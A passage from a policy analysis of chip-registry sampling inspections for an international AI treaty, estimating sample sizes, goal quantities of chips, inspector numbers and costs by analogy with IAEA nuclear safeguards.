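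If inspectors didn't investigate individual mismatches, they would have to judge whether the total was too high. To do that with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of 10,000 chips, they would need a sample of about 42,000 chips. On average, the sample would contain 42 mismatches without diversion and 63 with it, so inspectors would raise the alarm at about 53.

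| Honest entries that are wrong | Innocent mismatches in a sample of 4,650 | Sample needed without follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 42,000 |
| 0.45% | 21 | 164,000 |
| 1% | 47 | 353,000 |

*Own calculation for 10,000 diverted chips among 20.2 million, with 5% false alarms, 90% detection, a perfect test and a known rate of honest errors.*

The 0.45% row shows what would happen if owners failed to report a year of replacements at the rate Cui and colleagues found. The 0.1% in the first row is an assumption, and probably optimistic for a new registry with thousands of owners.

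All three rows also assume that inspectors know the honest error rate exactly, which they would not. If they believed it was 0.1% and it was really 0.15%, they would find as many mismatches with no diversion as they would expect from 10,000 diverted chips. The larger sample would then raise a false alarm about 90% of the time. Sloppy records would also help a cheater, because inspectors would have to allow for a higher error rate. A treaty should therefore penalize owners for poor records even when no chips are missing.

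Following up each mismatch should take far less work than inspecting another 37,000 chips. A sample of 4,650 would produce about seven mismatches if 10,000 chips had been diverted and honest errors ran at 0.1%. An owner could show a repair receipt, bring the chip back or prove that someone had mistyped the serial number.

Investigators have to follow up on mismatches thoroughly, though. If any unexplained mismatch triggers an alarm, they must explain about 99 of every 100 innocent ones to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%. If a diverter's false explanations convinced them to dismiss half of the mismatches caused by diversion, the chance of detection would fall from 90% to 68% (own calculations). Repair receipts should therefore come directly from the vendor, not the owner.

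### Chips that were never registered

If a million of the 20.2 million chips were unregistered, inspectors could find all the other 19.2 million where the registry lists them and still miss the unregistered million. At full speed, a million H100s could do as many operations in six days as it took to train Grok 4 (own calculation).

Iraq is the best-known nuclear precedent. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared at its Tuwaitha research center. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and broader access to look for undeclared activities.

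Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes several ways chips could stay outside a registry. Smuggled chips may lack the formal records that investigators would use to trace them. A state that expects a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips before it takes effect. States may also refuse to let others track chips in military data centers, and some may reject the treaty altogether. Barnett adds that even if a large share of the world's chips were registered, the rest could still be enough for a large training run.

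A material balance can reveal unregistered chips because it starts from the factories' output instead of the owners' declarations. For new chips, manufacturers could give inspectors a list of every serial number to match against the registry. Any serial numbers missing from the registry would identify which chips to look for, whereas a material balance at a plutonium plant shows only how many kilograms are missing. The last known buyer of each unregistered chip would have to explain where it went.

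The list of chips already sold would depend on how well manufacturers and resellers kept their records. If inspectors had to rely on estimates like Epoch AI's, a 1% error in the number of chips made could leave 202,000 chips unaccounted for. Barnett considers tracking new production much easier than finding chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

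A search for hidden chips would have to look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because data centers of that size need unusually large cooling equipment. In one test, analysis of satellite images identified every such data center in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. Satellites would probably reveal a million hidden chips housed in 100 large data centers, but probably not the same number spread across 10,000 containers. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a state trying to conceal a site might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

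Chips sent in for repair could also reveal unregistered stock. If a million hidden chips failed at the rate Cui and colleagues found, about 4,500 would break each year. If their owners sent 1% of those to the manufacturer, 45 unregistered serial numbers would turn up (own calculation). A careful owner would throw broken chips away, but smaller buyers who did not know their chips were unregistered might return them. Manufacturers could check every returned chip against the registry at little extra cost.

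Inspectors also need the right to enter buildings where no chips are registered. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a site they suspect. States are most likely to resist such visits at military sites. As a compromise, a state could register the serial numbers of its military chips without giving their locations. Inspectors could not sample those chips, but they would know the declaration was false if one turned up in a civilian data center or another country.

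## How many missing chips a treaty could tolerate, and the inspectors needed

Inspectors need to know how large a loss they must detect before they can decide how many chips to sample. For plutonium, nuclear inspectors use a threshold of 8 kg, called the significant quantity, and a separate deadline for detecting the loss. A chip treaty would also need a threshold and a deadline, and its negotiators would have to derive them from the AI training they want to prevent.

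### A chip equivalent of the significant quantity

If a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size, the natural goal quantity is the smallest number of chips that could complete such a run:

N = F / (a × u × t)

Here F is the forbidden compute in operations and a is the top speed of one chip in operations per second. The utilization, u, is the share of that speed that a training run achieves, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

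Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes a utilization of 50%, which its commentary calls realistic but optimistic. For a run of nine months (270 days), the formula gives

5 × 10^26 / (2 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 2.33 × 10^7) ≈ 21,400 chips

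The number of missing chips a treaty could tolerate depends heavily on the assumed length and efficiency of a cheater's run. A 90-day run would take 64,300 chips, and a nine-month run at 30% utilization would take 35,700. Treaty planners should assume an efficient and patient cheater, because that cheater would need the fewest chips.

The cheater might be more patient than today's developers. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, assuming that rivals keep getting better chips and algorithms. A treaty that stopped the rivals would remove much of the reason to hurry. A cheater willing to take two years would need 7,900 chips (own calculations).

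### A goal that shrinks every year

Better algorithms reduce F, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The commentary on the draft agreement cites a historical estimate that this compute falls threefold each year. Barnett gives estimates from threefold to 60-fold. At threefold a year, the goal of 21,400 chips would fall to about 7,100 after one year and 800 after three. At 60-fold, it would fall to about 360 after one year and six after two.

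Progress can also come in jumps. The commentary cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention with the same effect would reduce the goal from 21,400 chips to about 3,000, perhaps before inspectors knew about it.

Faster chips also lower the count, since about 9,300 of Google's TPUv7 chips could replace the 21,400 H100s. A treaty should therefore state its goal in H100-equivalents (H100e) and convert it to a number of chips for each model.

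Meanwhile the stock that inspectors have to sample from keeps growing. If its computing power grows 2.5-fold a year while the goal falls threefold, the number of inspections rises 7.5-fold a year:

| Years from now | Goal quantity | Inspections a year, stock fixed at 20.2 million | Inspections a year, stock growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,400 H100e | 2,170 | 2,170 |
| 1 | 7,100 H100e | 6,510 | 16,300 |
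| 2 | 2,400 H100e | 19,500 | 122,000 |
| 3 | 790 H100e | 58,500 | 914,000 |

*Own calculation for a 90% detection probability, a complete registry and a perfect test. Every chip counts as one H100, and algorithms improve threefold a year.*

A plan that needs two or three inspectors today would need more than 900 in three years, if each inspects 1,000 chips a year. The draft agreement would try to slow both trends by restricting research on better training methods and allowing limits on chip production. If those restrictions worked, the goal could stay roughly the same.

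If the goal quantity did not adjust automatically, somebody would have to keep lowering it. Any change to the IAEA's significant quantities becomes a political dispute among its member states. The draft agreement would allow a faster response, because the head of its technical body could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A goal quantity for sampling would need a similar procedure.

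### Limits that others have proposed

Fist and Grunewald's 2023 mail-in plan was designed to detect 10,000 missing chips, roughly one large training cluster at the time. That number is still reasonable, since Barnett thinks training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, and the nine-month example above falls between the two.

Scher and Thiergart use a smaller number, 5,000 chips, to illustrate a small or medium-sized cluster that could join others in a large training run, not to suggest how many chips a treaty could safely lose. Four such clusters would nearly reach the 21,400 chips in the example. Inspectors who ignored every site below 5,000 chips could therefore miss a forbidden run, even though no single site could complete it.

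Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in four proposed agreements, which vary widely. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would prohibit systems faster than 10^19 operations a second (about 10,000 H100s at 16-bit speed) and require licenses for those above 10^17 (about 100 H100s). Anthony Aguirre would set the two limits at 10^20 (about 100,000 H100s) and 10^18 (about 1,000).

Both proposals would also ban training runs above 10^27 operations, which would take 42,900 H100s nine months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* puts the limit at 10^25 operations, which 429 H100s could reach in the same time. The draft agreement puts it at 10^24, which would take 43 (own calculations, at 8-bit speed and 50% utilization). These limits differ by up to a factor of 1,000, so the goal quantities based on them would too.

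### The limit of 16 chips per unmonitored site

The draft agreement's strictest numerical limit would let owners keep up to 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside the monitored data centers. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if they worked together or if the connections between them exceeded 25 gigabits a second. A separate cap on total memory is meant to stop owners from linking small clusters for forbidden training.

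One objection is that the limit is far too strict. Sixteen H100s would need about 990 years to match the number of operations used to train Grok 4. Even if algorithms became ten times better and a cheater were willing to train for 50 years, equivalent training would take about 32 H100s (own calculations, at 8-bit speed and 50% utilization). On this reasoning, the treaty could allow twice as many chips per site, or four times as many if they ran at 16-bit speed.

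The draft's commentary starts from a much lower limit on training. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, where the ban applies, and 7.3 days to reach 10^22, where monitoring begins. The commentary justifies the low ban by saying that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that better algorithms will make small runs more capable. It adds that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s. A limit below 16 chips would be harder to enforce, because clusters of fewer than 100 may already be quite difficult to find, but the commentary says the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

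The objection is right that 16 chips are no threat today if the danger starts at Grok 4's scale. But better algorithms would shorten the 990 years those chips would need to match it. If algorithms improved threefold a year, 16 H100s could match Grok 4 with a one-year run after a little over six years of progress. With a limit of 64, that would be possible about 15 months sooner (own calculations). The case for a limit of 16 is therefore strong only if algorithms are likely to keep improving despite restrictions on research.

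In either case, 16 is the limit for one site, not the number of chips that could safely go missing worldwide. A thousand legal sites with 16 chips each would hold 16,000 unmonitored chips. Using 16 as the goal quantity for a worldwide sample is useful only as an extreme test of how much work sampling would require.

### From goals to inspectors

The next table gives the yearly sample for five goals, assuming a registry that lists all 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Shavit guessed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year. The table shows how many inspectors would be needed at that rate, and at 250 and 5,000 chips a year.

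| Missing chips to detect | Inspections a year | Inspectors at 250 chips each | Inspectors at 1,000 chips each | Inspectors at 5,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 464 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 4,650 | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 46,500 | 186 | 47 | 10 |
| 100 | 460,000 | 1,840 | 460 | 92 |
| 16 | 2.7 million | 10,831 | 2,708 | 542 |

*Own calculation for a 90% detection probability, a simple random draw without replacement and a perfect test, with the number of inspectors rounded up.*

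For comparison, the IAEA has a core group of over 275 inspectors, though the title of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher figure. NEI Magazine reports that they spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, or about 51 days each if there were 275 of them. They presumably spent much of the rest of the year on travel, preparation and reports.

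If chip inspectors divided their time in the same way, an inspector would have to check about 20 chips per day on site to reach 1,000 a year. That seems feasible if many of the chips are in one data center, but not if each randomly selected chip is in a different building. At five chips per day on site, an inspector would check only about 250 a year. The slower column may therefore be the safer guide for on-site checks, unless owners send the chips to the inspectors.

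An inspectorate the size of the IAEA's could meet a goal of 1,000 chips at either of the slower rates, but not a goal of 100. The IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That many data center visits would be enough for a goal of 1,000 if inspectors checked about 16 chips per visit and spread the visits widely enough to catch a diverter who empties a single site.

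These staff numbers leave out the people who would follow up false alarms. If 0.1% of registry entries were wrong, the plan for 1,000 missing chips would produce about 46 false alarms a year (own calculation).

### What the inspectors would cost

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of the operational regular budget. That is about €620,000 for each of 275 inspectors, including laboratories, equipment, analysts and offices. If each chip inspector cost the same and checked 1,000 chips, a goal of detecting 10,000 missing chips would cost about €3 million a year. The cost would rise to €29 million for a goal of 1,000 chips, about €290 million for 100 and about €1.7 billion for 16 (own calculations).

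Even the most extreme plan would cost only roughly 0.3% of the chips' value each year, since 20.2 million H100s would cost about $630 billion at the 2025 price given in the draft agreement. But the IAEA's member states rejected a proposal to raise its 2026 budget in line with prices and kept it at the 2025 level, while demand for its services was growing. A chip inspectorate ten times as expensive as the IAEA's verification work would need much stronger political support than nuclear inspections have.

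The IAEA manages with few inspectors partly because it does not have to recheck everything. Its summary for 2023 lists 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards. If the stock of AI chips were divided into that many goal quantities, each would be 86 chips. Detecting the loss of 86 chips by random sampling alone would take more than 500 inspectors, at 1,000 chips per inspector (own calculations). For nuclear material, seals and cameras remove much of the need for rechecking. Xinhua reports that the IAEA had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025 and verified more than 24,000 seals.

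Inspectors could also seal racks of chips, but technicians have to open racks for repairs. If 0.45% of chips need replacing each year, about 28% of 72-chip racks would need opening at least once that year (own calculation, assuming independent failures). Cameras would then have to cover the repairs, or an inspector would have to replace the seals. Seals would work better on storage rooms of spare chips than on racks in daily use.

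### The same guarantee in every country

Treaty members may want assurance about each rival, not just the world as a whole. If the goal is to detect a fixed number of missing chips, this requires no extra inspections, because the share of the stock to inspect in the IAEA's sample-size formula depends only on the number of missing items and the detection probability. To have a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips, inspectors would need to check about 0.023% of the stock, or one chip in 4,300, regardless of the country's size.

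| | Registered chips | Inspections for a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 missing |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 15 million | 3,453 |
| Country B | 4 million | 920 |
| Country C | 1 million | 230 |
| Country D | 200,000 | 45 |
| Sum of the four | 20.2 million | 4,648 |
| One worldwide sample | 20.2 million | 4,650 |

*Own calculation for an invented division of the world's chips, with a perfect test.*

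The four national samples together are almost exactly the same size as one worldwide sample. They can also detect theft spread across the four countries. If 2,500 chips vanished from each country, each national sample would have at most about a 44% chance of detecting the loss, but the four together would still have a 90% chance.

The result would be very different if the goal were to detect the loss of a set percentage of chips. Detecting a 5% loss takes about 45 inspections in any large stock, so separate guarantees for 190 countries would take about 8,550 inspections, compared with 45 for a single worldwide guarantee (own calculation). A treaty that set the same percentage for every country in order to treat them alike would use most of its inspections in countries with few chips, and would still tolerate the loss of 750,000 chips in country A.

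Separate guarantees add some work that the formula leaves out, such as travel and negotiating access with every government. A small country may also object that a goal of 10,000 chips means little when its neighbor has only 8,000. At the standard rate, inspectors would check about two of those 8,000 a year. If neighbors wanted a goal of 1,000 in that country, it would take about 18 inspections, so stricter local guarantees require few inspections where the stock is small.

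The IAEA applies more frequent and intensive checks to more sensitive materials and to the faster routes by which a state could acquire one significant quantity (SQ). *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the agency estimates the time each state would need to acquire one SQ by each possible route. The agency classes a route as near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if it would take up to five years, and long term if it would take more than five.

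A chip treaty could copy this by inspecting more often in countries with skilled AI developers and spare electricity, but a better starting point is a uniform rate, with extra inspections wherever there is specific evidence of risk. Smugglers can fly chips to another country, and developers can use them over the internet from anywhere. A country with no AI industry could therefore be an attractive place to divert chips, and a lower sampling rate there would make it more so.

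### Detection over repeated years

A plan designed for 10,000 chips also has some chance of detecting smaller losses, and this chance grows if inspectors draw a new sample every year. Suppose they make 4,650 inspections a year, spread evenly over the months, and the missing chips stay missing:

| Chips missing | Chance of detection in 3 months | In 1 year | In 3 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
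| 10,000 | 44% | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 21% | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 2% | 7% | 21% |

*Own calculation for a stock of 20.2 million chips and a perfect test. Each year's draw is independent of the last.*

The chance of missing 1,000 chips in one year is 0.1^(1,000/10,000), or 79%. The chance of missing them ten years in a row is that figure to the tenth power, or 10%. Inspectors would therefore need ten years to have the same 90% chance of detecting the loss of 1,000 chips that they have of detecting the loss of 10,000 in one year.

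The long-run chance of detection is some deterrent to a company that expects to be in business for decades, unless it can write off the missing chips as broken.

But at 8-bit speed and 50% utilization, 1,000 H100s could match the training compute of GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 operations, in under eight months. By then, inspectors would have had only a 14% chance of noticing the missing chips. By the time they had a 50% chance, after three years, the cheater could have finished four such runs and be well into a fifth (own calculations).

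A treaty that tied its deadline to the length of a training run could require a 90% chance of detecting the loss before the forbidden run ends. As in Shavit's plan, the chance of detection depends on the total chip time, and for a given chip model and utilization, that depends only on the size of the run. Inspectors therefore would not have to guess how long the run will last.

| Size of the forbidden run | H100 chip-years | Chance of detection before it ends, at 4,650 inspections a year | Inspections a year for a 90% chance |
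|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 32 | 0.7% | 1.47 million |
| 10^25 | 317 | 7% | 147,000 |
| 10^26 | 3,170 | 52% | 14,700 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 15,900 | 97% | 2,930 |

*Own calculation for a stock of 20.2 million H100s at 8-bit speed and 50% utilization. The chips go missing when the run starts, inspectors work from an up-to-date registry throughout the year, and the test is perfect.*

Three inspectors checking 1,000 chips each could meet this deadline for a run of Grok 4's size. The draft agreement's ban at 10^24 operations would require almost 1,500 inspectors, which helps explain why the draft relies on continuous monitoring of every large cluster. The draft's registry could not support such a deadline anyway, because member states would update it only every 90 days and 1,000 H100s can do 10^24 operations in 12 days.

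Detection on the last day of a run would also be too late to stop it. To have the same 90% chance of detection by the halfway point, inspectors would need to double the number of checks. They would still have to trace the other missing chips from the first one they noticed.

A cheater would probably lose some of this advantage by having to collect the chips first. Suppose a cheater diverts 64,300 chips at a steady pace over a year and then trains for 90 days. By the time the run started, the chips would have been missing for a total of about 32,000 chip-years, twice as many as during the run itself. A minimal plan of 464 inspections a year, designed to detect 100,000 missing chips, would have a 31% chance of detecting the diversion during the run alone and a 67% chance over the collection year and the run combined (own calculations). A cheater who already owns a large data center could avoid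 the added risk of detection by diverting all its chips at once.
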